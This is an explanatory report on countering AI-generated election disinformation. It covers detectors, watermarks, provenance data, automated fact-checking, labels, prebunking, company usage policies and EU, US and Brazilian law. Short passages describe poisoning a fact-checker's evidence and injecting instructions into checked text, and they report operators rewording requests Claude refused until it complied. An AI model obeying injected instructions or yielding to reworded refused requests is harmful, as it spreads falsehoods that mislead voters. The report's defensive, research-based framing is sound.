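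A file's origin still matters when the file is used as evidence. For example, a video of a whistleblower is not evidence if a model generated the person in it. Investigators can look for statistical traces of AI generation, a watermark that the generator hid in its output, or a signed record attached to the file. Only the statistical approach works without the maker's cooperation.

### Statistical detectors

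Some text detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, because models tend to pick likely words. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold.

AI-text detectors can do very well on clean examples. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. Even so, a perfect score on 200 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, and text in actual use often mixes human and machine writing.

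For a harder test, described in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each of 642 research paper abstracts or write a new one from the article. Visokay and colleagues tested a downloadable version of Pangram on web pages from before 2022, when almost none contained AI text, and measured how often it missed known AI writing. They also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on some of the same material.

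| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.2 | 0% of abstracts from 2013–15 | 14–19% |
| GPTZero | 0% of abstracts from 2013–15 | 38–44% |
| Downloadable Pangram | 4.5% of English-only pages, 28.5% of bilingual pages | 28% in English, 64% in other languages |
| Pangram 4 | 0.01% of web pages | 29% in languages other than English |

The researchers had set the downloadable version to flag 1% of human text in their test collections, so its false alarm rate rose at least fourfold on real pages. An error rate measured on one kind of text does not reliably predict the rate on another. Even a low rate produces many false accusations when most of the texts are human-written, just as scanning a whole platform for fake accounts wrongly flags many genuine ones.

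Detectors struggle most with text that AI has only lightly edited. When Gemini only improved the wording of recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 80% of them and GPTZero 49%. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) also found that false alarms are still a major problem, particularly when the task goes beyond deciding whether a machine wrote the text. Karr and colleagues also ran the AI versions through a commercial tool that disguises machine writing, and the detectors then caught about 4% or fewer. A detector can therefore flag an honest writer who had some help from AI and miss an operator who deliberately disguised AI text.

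AI-text detectors can seriously harm people whose writing they flag. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how common AI text is, because an analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them:

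true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector flags 25% of pages, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 70%, the true share of AI-generated pages is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 31%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different languages and types of site. The corrected share still doesn't identify which pages are AI-generated.

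Image detectors vary just as widely. In May 2026, NewsGuard tested five of them on 15 authentic photographs. Two made no mistakes, and the worst called six photographs fake. The sample is too small to rank the tools, but errors like these can discredit evidence of a crime. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* describes a Guardian report in which AI tools dismissed authentic photographs of graves in Minab, Iran. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* found that detectors did better on fake audio. General chatbots are no substitute for detectors, since most of those the Brennan Center tested failed to recognise fake election images.

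### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator adds while producing a text, image or recording. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the basic scheme for text in 2023. Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the change because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways.

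Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number that are green and *γ* the share of the vocabulary on each green list, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The *z*-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens lies above what chance would produce. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token article contains 140 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so *z* is 5.7. Text without the watermark would score that high only about once in 100 million tries.

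A short post gives much weaker evidence. If 28 of its 40 tokens are green, the share is the same 70%, but *z* is only 2.5. With a threshold of 4, which about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts would pass, the detector would need 100 tokens at that share. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token article, about 120 tokens will be green and *z* will drop to 2.8. The scheme also works poorly on passages such as legal quotations, where only one next word is acceptable.

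In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that paraphrasing can defeat every method of watermarking text and that all these methods perform worse on short passages. They consider watermarks for images, audio and video more reliable.

The most widely used system is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023. Google had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. InfoQ (2026) reports that a year later the total was over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that anyone can now use its detector on images, video and audio, and that OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao also apply the mark, with Apple to follow. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns that heavy compression, filters or edits can stop the detector from finding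 the mark. In one case, the detector failed to find it in a photograph of a screen showing a Google image.

A detected SynthID mark is therefore good evidence that a participating company's AI made or altered the file. A negative result is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't used, because the file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, and someone who runs a downloadable model can leave out watermarking. If the detector is open to everyone, attackers can use its results to learn about the watermark. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public.

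### Signed provenance data

Provenance data is a record of where a file came from and how people edited it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Microsoft. Its records are publicly known as Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a manifest, a list of statements such as "this camera took the picture" or "AI changed the background". The device or program then calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and signs the manifest and hash with a private key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. If someone has changed the picture or the manifest, the check should fail.

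According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), that guarantee covers only tampering with the credentials and with certain parts of the file, and the standard lets the signer exclude other parts from the check. The signature also can't establish that the signer was honest. Young and colleagues stress that valid provenance data doesn't prove that the content is true, so the photograph of the burglary would pass every check despite its false caption.

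*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the standard's adoption from October 2023, when Leica released the M11-P, the first consumer camera to support it. Adobe's programs and several image generators now attach manifests, and InfoQ reports that Google is extending them to pictures and video from its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones. But this list of products doesn't show how many of the pictures people see still have their manifests. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the manifest, and anyone can remove it to hide a file's origin.

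*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing provenance data would backfire only if viewers treated missing data as suspicious, which makes sense only when nearly all genuine content carries it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are fake and none of the fakes has a provenance manifest. If 5% of the genuine images have one, 955 images lack it and 10.5% of those are fake, hardly more than the 10% among all the images. If 95% of the genuine images have one, only 145 images lack it and 69% of those are fake. The other 45 would still be genuine, perhaps taken by people with old phones or by witnesses with good reason to hide their identity.

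Attackers can also reverse the signals to make a genuine picture look synthetic or a fake look genuine. An "edited with AI" label with no further detail might not distinguish a photograph with one retouched corner from a wholly invented scene. Young and colleagues therefore want verification sites to show where the edits are. They recommend combining a signed manifest with a watermark that links to a stored copy of the manifest for the most reliable result, so that the record can survive if a platform strips the original. They don't think ordinary offline cameras can offer the same confidence unless the signing key is stored in secure hardware.

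They are less keen on fingerprinting, which compares a compact summary of a file with a database of summaries of known files. Fingerprinting is expensive at scale and can't give a high-confidence result, but it helps investigators who examine individual files by hand.

### Automated fact-checking

To find out whether police arrested Venn, a fact-checker has to compare the claim with evidence. Software can now do part of that work in four steps.

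1. **Finding the claim.** The software searches posts and speeches for statements that someone could check. "Police arrested Clara Venn on Tuesday" qualifies, while "Venn is a disgrace" doesn't. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* reports that Full Fact's tools monitor around 350,000 sentences a day and pass possible falsehoods to people for review.
2. **Retrieving evidence.** It turns the claim into search queries and collects police statements, court records and local news.
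3. **Reaching a verdict.** A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. **Explaining the verdict.** The model writes a short account with links to its sources. These need checking too. In a test by the company Velora, AI research tools found correct facts but cited a secondary page instead of the original source in between 5% and nearly half of their briefings.

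*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a July 2026 survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues, describes a shift from models that judge a claim directly to systems that look up evidence, and then to agents that divide the steps among themselves. Looking up evidence makes a system rely less on what the model learnt in training. But the survey finds that most test datasets cover only one or two of the things a real checker needs, such as the claim's wording, people's reactions to it and outside evidence. A high score on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would work in real use.

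Errors also add up along the way. If a system finds 95% of the relevant claims, retrieves adequate evidence for 85% of those and judges 90% of the rest correctly, it gets the right result for

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 73%

of them. A fairly accurate checker can also fail to help its readers. Among the work that the survey cites is an experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, in which a language model correctly identified 90% of false headlines. On average its verdicts didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People lost belief in true headlines that the model wrongly called false, and gained belief in false ones when it said it was unsure.

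Operators can also attack the checker. They may plant documents that support a false claim, or make reliable documents harder to find. Using a better model doesn't fix a collection of evidence that has been tampered with. The text being checked can also contain instructions that the model mistakes for its own. Models tend to accept a fluent argument with a false step in it, and in a system with several agents, one agent's mistake can spread to the others.

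One defence is to have the model judge each document separately before combining the results, so a single poisoned page has less influence. This should work when most of the documents are sound. In a data void, where all eleven pages about Venn's arrest repeat the same made-up story, the system would also have to recognise them as copies of one source. Other methods rate the reliability of sources or trace a bad answer back to the document that caused it. Wei and colleagues found no defences in the misinformation literature aimed directly at attacks that suppress good evidence, or at planted documents that work across many topics. They recommend keeping a person involved in the process and keeping a record that others can audit.

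### Corrections and labels

A correct verdict on a piece of content helps only if it changes what people believe. In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, reviewed the experiments on false AI content. The review covered 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Participants in more recent studies found false AI text more accurate and credible than those in earlier studies did, but they were more sceptical of fake images and video.

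In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), conclude that text is now a more immediate danger than deepfakes, although they say policymakers have been right to worry about deepfakes. The trend supports paying more attention to text, but it is weaker evidence for ranking text above deepfakes. The studies used different falsehoods and mostly measured how credible the material seemed, which doesn't capture the harm one convincing video can do the day before a vote. Most of the participants were also in the United States or Western Europe.

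Ordinary fact-checks are broadly effective at reducing false beliefs, according to *False and Misleading Information*, a review for the UK government by Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026). But the review also describes a well-replicated "continued influence effect", in which a falsehood still affects people's reasoning after they have accepted the correction. A voter may agree that police never arrested Venn and still feel that there is something shady about her. An analysis of 52 experimental samples with 6,878 people found that corrections work better when they supply a replacement explanation. For example, telling voters that police visited the office because of a burglary should work better than only telling them that the arrest story is false.

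Labels are quicker to attach than a full explanation, but their effect depends on their wording. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed posts with misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, those would be drops of roughly 3.5, 6 and 7 points. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. A label saying only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with it.

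Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the experiments can't show how labels affect content that isn't misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues cite other research in which calling a headline AI-generated made people doubt it whether or not it was true, because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story. Labelling all AI content, as some laws require platforms to do, will therefore cast doubt on accurate material too. When only some false posts carry a warning, people may also find the unlabelled ones more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect.

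The IPIE has become less confident in labels. Its *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023), which analysed 43 experiments, found growing agreement that both labels and corrections worked. The 2026 review reports only modest average effects for labels, with wide variation, and advises against relying on them alone.

### Warnings given in advance

The best-supported countermeasure in the 2026 review was giving people corrective information before they saw the falsehood, such as a short explanation of how AI systems produce text and why they make errors. Valenzuela and Herasimenka estimate its effect on the credibility of false content at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Many psychologists call this approach prebunking or inoculation, because it often exposes people to a weak form of a manipulative argument and explains the trick. For example, before any story about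 Venn appears, an election office might tell voters that fake local news sites tend to report arrests shortly before polling day.

The benefit of inoculation fades, but Baird and colleagues report that it can last up to three months if people receive brief reminders. They also cite a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 people, in which inoculation made misinformation seem less credible and accurate information more credible, but didn't significantly change whether people intended to share misinformation. Longer media literacy courses build broader skills, but these also fade, and one study found no remaining effect after six months.

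General warnings about AI have worked less well than lessons about particular tricks. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information overall without significantly reducing the influence of a misleading article. A correction after the article reduced that influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The viewers judged more news to be false but became no better at telling true news from false.

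That kind of suspicion is harmful because most news is true. If a reader sees 95 true headlines and five false ones, and a warning makes them reject an extra fifth of each, they avoid one falsehood but wrongly dismiss 19 true reports. However, another meta-analysis in the UK review, with over 37,000 participants, found that inoculation improved people's judgement without making them more sceptical of everything. Anyone testing a warning should therefore include true items and report the results for them separately.

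### Crowd-written notes

Professional fact-checkers can cover only a fraction of what people post. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would favour the larger political camp, so the algorithm that X published looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It fits each rating with

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

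If only Venn's supporters like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's quality score stays low. If her opponents like it too, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the quality score rises until the note passes the threshold for display.

People seem to trust these notes. In a 2024 experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that participants considered notes more trustworthy than plain warnings that a post was misleading, largely because the notes gave context. But notes are slow to appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cuts a post's later reposts by about 46% but its total reposts by only about 12%, which suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. The requirement for agreement also leaves many accurate notes unpublished on the most divisive subjects, because the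 two camps rarely agree in their ratings.

### Corrective conversations with AI

A conversation can address someone's particular reasons for a belief, which a label or a short note can't. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in a 2024 study in *Science*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group discussed a neutral subject with the model. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and roughly a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale.

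The effect showed no sign of fading after two months, whereas the effects in most of the persuasion experiments described earlier shrank by well over half within one month. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The model also left belief in real conspiracies largely intact, so it wasn't just making people doubt everything.

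Later experiments help explain the result. When the same researchers told the model to persuade without using facts and evidence, the effect largely disappeared. A team led by Esther Boissin found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so special trust in AI doesn't seem to explain the effect. But the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues found that a model could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it could weaken it, so the technique's safety depends on who writes the model's instructions. The technique also requires believers who are willing to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot, and the researchers paid their participants to do so.

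People may also come to depend on AI's help. EU DisinfoLab summarises a month-long MIT Media Lab study in which conversations with AI immediately improved people's accuracy at spotting false information by 21%. By the fourth week, their accuracy without the AI was 15.3% below its starting level, mainly because they missed more fabricated items. A newsroom or school that introduces such a tool should occasionally test people without it, since their scores with it would not show the decline.

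## Setting rules for developers, platforms and political campaigns

The first rules an operator encounters are usually in an AI company's usage policy. The policy works like a contract, so someone who breaks it can lose their account but hasn't necessarily broken the law. Companies can change these policies far faster than a parliament can pass a law, and new versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies took effect in November 2026.

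### Usage policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban deceiving voters, but they treat honest campaigning differently.

OpenAI has the strictest rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which includes discouraging people from voting. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Clara Venn could have ChatGPT draft a speech that she will give herself, but not separate emails for renters and homeowners, even if the emails were accurate and her staff checked each one.

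OpenAI says these limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Before the 2024 elections, it gave a more specific reason, that it didn't yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Experiments have since found that adding a voter's details to a prompt makes messages only slightly more persuasive. This weakens the earlier reason, though a ban on bulk messaging also limits the volume of messages.

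Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules on political content. It used to ban all campaign and lobbying content, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) said users had found that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The update narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting also ended on 12 November 2026.

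The same revision gathered Anthropic's scattered rules on covert activity into one section. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had been using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The *Usage Policy* now forbids invented people and outlets, hidden sponsorship, and building or selling software for such campaigns, whether the purpose is political or commercial. It also forbids filling the sources that AI systems draw on with sites falsely presented as independent of one another. This rule would apply even if everything the sites published were true.

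Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans users from making misleading claims about democratic processes, or claiming that a human alone made AI content, "in order to deceive". Google may allow exceptions for education, art or a substantial public benefit. The intent requirement protects honest mistakes and satire, but Google can rarely tell a user's intent from a single prompt.

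The table applies the three policies to Venn's election.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn drafts a speech to give herself | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Her campaign generates 10,000 truthful, personalised texts in its own name | Banned | Allowed if automated messages don't conceal that AI made them | No specific ban, unless they are spam |
| A rival posts true reports through invented residents | Banned | Banned | Probably banned as a deceptive action |
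| A rival publishes the false arrest story | Banned | Banned | Banned if meant to deceive |

A policy matters only if the company enforces it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% and 90%, respectively. These longer conversations are the more relevant test because the operators in Bangui and Malaysia also worked through long exchanges and reworded requests that Claude refused.

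Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week broke the company's election rules, which would be about five conversations. The company was mainly studying how Americans use its consumer app, so the figure is weak evidence about misuse by a foreign contractor who connects his own software to the model.

### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

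In addition to usage policies for customers, a developer may have a frontier safety framework that governs its own conduct. The framework lists the abilities that could make a model severely dangerous and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. Companies disagree about whether persuasion should be one of the listed abilities.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list that April. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

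Propaganda is old and usually works slowly, so it fits the last two criteria badly. A false story on the eve of a vote fits them better, because correcting the story afterward does not undo the result. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that much of the answer to persuasion has to come from society but said OpenAI should still track it.

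OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to meet EU and Californian legal requirements. It lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and includes influence operations and election interference in the definition. It sets graded risk levels for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework after a model came close to that framework's critical threshold for hacking.

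Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite in September 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models because the harm would build relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

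The threshold doesn't give a number for how large an effect counts as "substantial". Google DeepMind (2026) ties it to the manipulation experiments on 10,101 people, but the size of the effect varied by topic and country, so someone still has to decide where the line falls. The framework also lets Google consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but if every company did it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

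Anthropic splits its approach to manipulation between two documents, much as OpenAI does. It says the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't cover manipulation, but it does assess manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework.

Evidence from real campaigns, where the audience mattered more than the text, gives good support to OpenAI's case for monitoring. But developers can't monitor open-weight models that people download and run themselves. Testing models beforehand is also more feasible than OpenAI implies. In April, Anthropic reported testing whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign unaided. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards off, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

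### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, doesn't prohibit political falsehoods. Its Article 50 requires disclosure instead, and divides the duty between those who build AI systems and those who use them:

- A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- A company that offers a generator must mark its text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as synthetic.
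- An organisation that publishes a deepfake must say that it is artificial. For satire and fiction, the notice can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.
- An organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

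A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The first draft, from December 2025, said that no single marking technique was good enough and that companies should combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. It also proposed a common icon for deepfakes.

The editorial exemption in Article 50 means that newspapers don't have to label every article a chatbot helped to edit. A fake news site can claim the same exemption by naming an invented editor. An invented editor can't take legal responsibility, so the exemption wouldn't apply, but a regulator would first have to discover that the editor doesn't exist.

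Another part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always consider. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined but is still bound by the Act. Under the code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so OpenAI could list manipulation without yet defining any levels of it. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

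The main law for platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their design and algorithms could harm elections and public debate, act on what they find, and pay for an independent audit each year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Since July 2025, a code of conduct on disinformation has served as a benchmark for compliance. Its signatories promise to cut off advertising money for disinformation, act against fake accounts, and work with fact-checkers. X left the code's predecessor in 2023 but still has to obey the DSA.

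The Commission's election guidelines, published in March 2024, recommend that platforms label AI content, staff a dedicated team for each election and agree on emergency procedures with the authorities. An update was still pending in December 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation. Enforcement varies by country. When claims of fraud spread before Spain's election on 29 November, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that the national regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act.

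A separate regulation on political advertising, in force since October 2025, requires labels and restricts targeting. Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply. EU DisinfoLab reports that a Romanian group still found 437 ads with political content on Facebook, only 21 of which carried a political label. Platforms that say they no longer accept political ads therefore still need to be checked.

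None of these laws punishes whoever runs a disinformation campaign. The 2026 threat report from the EU's diplomatic service addresses this with a "deterrence playbook", which shifts effort from answering each false story to deterring the organisers. It uses measures such as public exposure, sanctions, prosecution and action against the companies and infrastructure that campaigns depend on. Sanctions still have to be enforced. France's media regulator sent formal notices telling Meta, Telegram and X to block accounts of sanctioned Russian media, after the platforms had either not answered earlier letters or only cut off the accounts' income.

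### The United States

Most American rules on political deepfakes are state laws, and more than half the states have one. Some of these laws ban deceptive synthetic media about a candidate for a period before an election, while others allow it if it carries a label. Texas passed the first of the bans in 2019, covering the 30 days before an election.

In 2024, California passed two laws on materially deceptive election content. One banned its distribution for 120 days before a vote, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a synthetic Kamala Harris voice, sued, and X and other plaintiffs joined the litigation. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He ruled that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the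 federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

California's ban had exempted labelled parody, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video. In Kohls's case, it would have filled the screen. A narrower labelling rule might be upheld, and the rulings don't determine whether other states' laws will be. OpenAI supports a federal bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). The bill would face the same constitutional test.

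Rules about identity have fared somewhat better. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the number they came from, so it didn't have to decide whether anything in the message was false. But a jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025, and he said he wouldn't pay the fine.

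Meanwhile the federal government has dismantled much of its own work on foreign influence. In early 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the cybersecurity agency CISA suspended its work on election disinformation, and the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center. The National Science Foundation cancelled research grants on misinformation. The administration said that such programmes had led platforms to suppress lawful opinions. The Supreme Court considered that complaint in 2024 but rejected the case because the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials had caused their injuries, so it didn't decide whether those officials had acted unlawfully.

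In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so the instruction doesn't change what is legal, but assessors who use the framework as a checklist may never examine the risk if the term is missing. The plan also calls for standards to help courts recognise deepfakes offered as evidence, so the government still treats some synthetic deception as a problem.

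These cuts leave AI companies, platforms and foreign agencies to expose most campaigns aimed at Americans. The dispute has also spread abroad. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA.

### Brazil

Brazil gives much of this power to its Superior Electoral Court, which organises elections, writes binding rules for campaigns and judges those who break them. In February 2024 the court banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even when the person shown has agreed. It requires labels on other synthetic campaign material. A candidate who breaks the ban can be disqualified or lose the seat, and a platform that fails to remove prohibited material promptly can share the liability.

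The threat of losing office deters politicians far more than the threat of losing a chatbot account. The court can also act during a campaign, when a ruling still makes a difference. Brazil can enforce orders against foreign companies too. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide for more than a month, until the company complied.

The electoral court also acts against platforms that interfere too much. EU DisinfoLab reports that during the 2026 presidential runoff, the court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' posts without justification and ruled that algorithms may not recommend candidates. Meta blamed technical failures for the disputed restrictions and denied favouring either side. The weakness of the Brazilian system is that it gives a few judges so much power. If they misjudge what is false or favour one camp, people may vote before anyone can correct the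 decision.

### Comparing the kinds of rule

All these measures rely on four methods. The table rates each one on whether authorities can enforce it, whether it reaches open-weight models and foreign operators, and how easily a government could use it against critics.

| Kind of rule | Enforcement | Open-weight models and foreign operators | Use against dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on false or synthetic content | Works against known people at home; slow where falsity is disputed | Applies whatever model wrote the text, but rarely reaches authors abroad | Easy |
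| Labelling | Works with large companies; hard to check for text | Users can strip the marks; foreign operators ignore the duty | Moderate |
| Duty to assess risk | Works through audits and fines, if the regulator has staff and powers | Platforms must deal with foreign posts from any model; developers lose control after release | Moderate, and hard for outsiders to see |
| Limits on covert behaviour | Needs logs and account data, mostly held by companies | Applies whatever the model; platforms can remove foreign networks | Depends on how the law treats anonymity |

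Distance matters more than the size of the fine. Roughly,

expected penalty = chance of identification × chance of collection × fine

Suppose the fine is $6 million and investigators identify half of all offenders. If a court can collect from a domestic consultant 60% of the time, the expected penalty is $1.8 million. If it can collect from a foreign contractor 1% of the time, the expected penalty is $30,000, or a twentieth of the yearly budget in the Rybar-linked proposal. Even if the fine were doubled, the expected penalty would still be a minor business expense for the contractor. It is more effective to act against what the contractor needs inside the country, such as accounts, advertising, web hosting and payments.

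Rules that rely on the generator to mark its output work least well for open-weight models. Article 50 applies to open-source systems, so developers have to build marking in, but users can switch it off. Google's framework likewise notes that releasing a model's weights may allow others to remove its safeguards. Labels therefore appear mainly on content from honest users and careless operators, though they still have some value for images.

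Content bans have the worst record of abuse. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years, and used the law against people who described what its soldiers had done in Ukraine. A well-meaning legislature might write a law with similar wording. Russia's was open to abuse because the state decided what was false and no independent court could overrule it.

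Duties to assess risk leave more decisions to the companies, which makes these duties harder for officials to abuse openly. But "harm to public debate" is vague, and a company that fears a fine may remove lawful posts before any official asks it to. Regulators can reduce this danger by publishing their requests to platforms and requiring platforms to report how much legitimate speech they removed by mistake. Company policies can also help, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude to identify content for a government to censor, although Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

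### The free-speech objection

Critics of these laws argue that no authority can be trusted to decide political truth, especially one whose leaders are standing for re-election. Officials make mistakes, and a claim that looks false may later prove correct. The fear of punishment also silences people who are telling the truth but can't prove it. These critics think lies should be rebutted publicly rather than punished. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The Court refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to remove constitutional protection from speech.

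Answering a lie takes time, though, and depends on the audience knowing who is speaking. If thirty invented neighbours say that police arrested Clara Venn, her office's denial looks like one voice against thirty. Many researchers therefore propose rules against deception about identity, whether or not the message is true. A regulator could use logs and payment records to check whether the thirty neighbours exist and whether one person controls them, and the result wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of Venn. Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns and the EU's definition of foreign information manipulation both take this approach. Part of X's €120 million fine in 2025 also concerned identity, because the Commission found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts it had verified.

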